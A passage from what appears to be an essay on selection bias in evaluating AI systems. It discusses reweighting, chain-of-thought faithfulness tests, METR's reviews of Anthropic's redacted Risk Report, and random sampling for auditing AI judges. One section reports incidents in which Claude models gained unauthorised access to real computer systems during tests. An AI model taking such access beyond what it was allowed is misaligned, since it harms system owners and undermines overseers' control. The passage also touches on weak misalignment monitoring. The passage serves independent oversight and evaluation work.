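In the flattering case, reweighting makes the error worse. The raw figure was only 2.5 points too high because the party's flattering choices partly cancelled the effect of the excess hard claims. Reweighting corrects for that excess but not for the flattering choices. An evaluator who sees only the chosen claims cannot tell which row applies.

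Pan and Pan (2026) measured a failure of this kind in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They gave 1,000 arithmetic tasks to the language model GLM-5.3, then changed an intermediate value in each and checked whether the model gave the right new answer. It did so on 50.7% of all tasks, but on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. Evaluating only the tasks a model answers correctly, as some researchers do, would have overstated the result here by 7.4 percentage points.

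The correctly answered tasks tended to involve fewer operations, so Pan and Pan reweighted by the number of operations. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap, leaving the estimate 5 to 6 points too high. In a separate breakdown, 4.2 of the 7.4 points came from differences among tasks with the same number of operations. The gap had the same sign in three other models but was statistically significant in only one. No party in this experiment was trying to mislead anyone, so the gap could be larger when a party is.

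Polling has the same problem. According to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), the paper's correction methods assume that people's recorded traits fully explain who takes part, despite abundant evidence against this. Kawano and colleagues ran a test with people's ratings of language models' responses, sampling rejected responses about twice as often as the others. The bias in the average rating persisted as the sample grew.

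### METR's access to Anthropic's evidence

Companies select evidence when they argue that their own models are safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a redacted version of its safety assessment, the *Risk Report*, in August 2026. The report argues, among other things, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic is the arguing party, and readers of the public version have to judge the argument without the examples it withheld.

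Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Someone who accepted the public case for the monitoring would expect more protection from it as the models improve.

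The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so the company had still chosen what they saw, and the claims were not drawn at random. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.

METR later received much more access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used the private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could not examine most of the reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it might help competitors.

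Outside access can also reveal that a list of cases is incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

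A random sample would have been a poor way to find these incidents. If 3,000 random transcripts contained no incidents, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.1%, which still allows up to 481,000 incidents among 481 million transcripts. For events this rare, searching the whole list is more useful, and outsiders can help most by checking that the list is complete.

### Objections to independent sourcing

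Outsiders may not think of the claims that matter most. An AI might propose a new attack on a cipher, or a proof step that no expert would have listed. Evaluators can instead have outsiders choose the tasks and let the AI write the claims. They then draw tasks at random and judge only the AI's final answer to each, so that it can't improve the accuracy figure by adding trivial claims. They can also invite the AI to submit claims of its own, but should report the judge's accuracy on those separately. In the search arm, the AI can also write new claims, provided someone else can establish whether they are true.

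Known correct answers are often unavailable where oversight is most needed, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that oversight methods may do well only in fields that have them. A random sample of checkable claims measures accuracy only on checkable claims, so applying the result to other claims is a guess.

Evaluators can reduce the number of expert answers they need by using prediction-powered inference, which Kawano and colleagues describe. The technique runs an automatic grader on the whole pool of claims and corrects the result using expert answers on a random sample. Suppose the grader rates the judge as right on 91% of the pool. On the sample, experts find that the grader wrongly credits the judge on 5% of claims and wrongly faults it on 1%. The evaluators subtract the difference of 4 points and get 87%. In this example, they need about 250 expert answers for a margin of error of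 3 points, compared with 480 without the grader. The technique corrects for bias in the grader only if the sample is random, and it still can't be used on claims that no expert can settle.

Training also changes which claims arise, as with the induced distributions in recursive debate, so the evaluators have to draw a new sample for each version. They should use fresh claims in case the AI has trained on the old ones. After deployment, they can audit a small random sample of live claims. Sixteen claims a day give 480 in a month, enough for a margin of about 3 points if accuracy is near 87%. Kawano and colleagues mention that Pinterest uses daily random samples to estimate how much content breaks its rules. A monthly average can still hide a sudden change in the last few days.

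Finally, outside sources have their own interests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

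A public random seed leaves little discretion in the draw, but people with a stake in the result still compile the list of claims and decide which answers are correct. Evaluators can commission lists from groups with opposing interests, such as the developer's customers and its critics, and report the judge's accuracy on each. If the judge is right on 87% of the customers' list and 70% of the critics', readers know that the choice of source matters and can compare the lists to see why.
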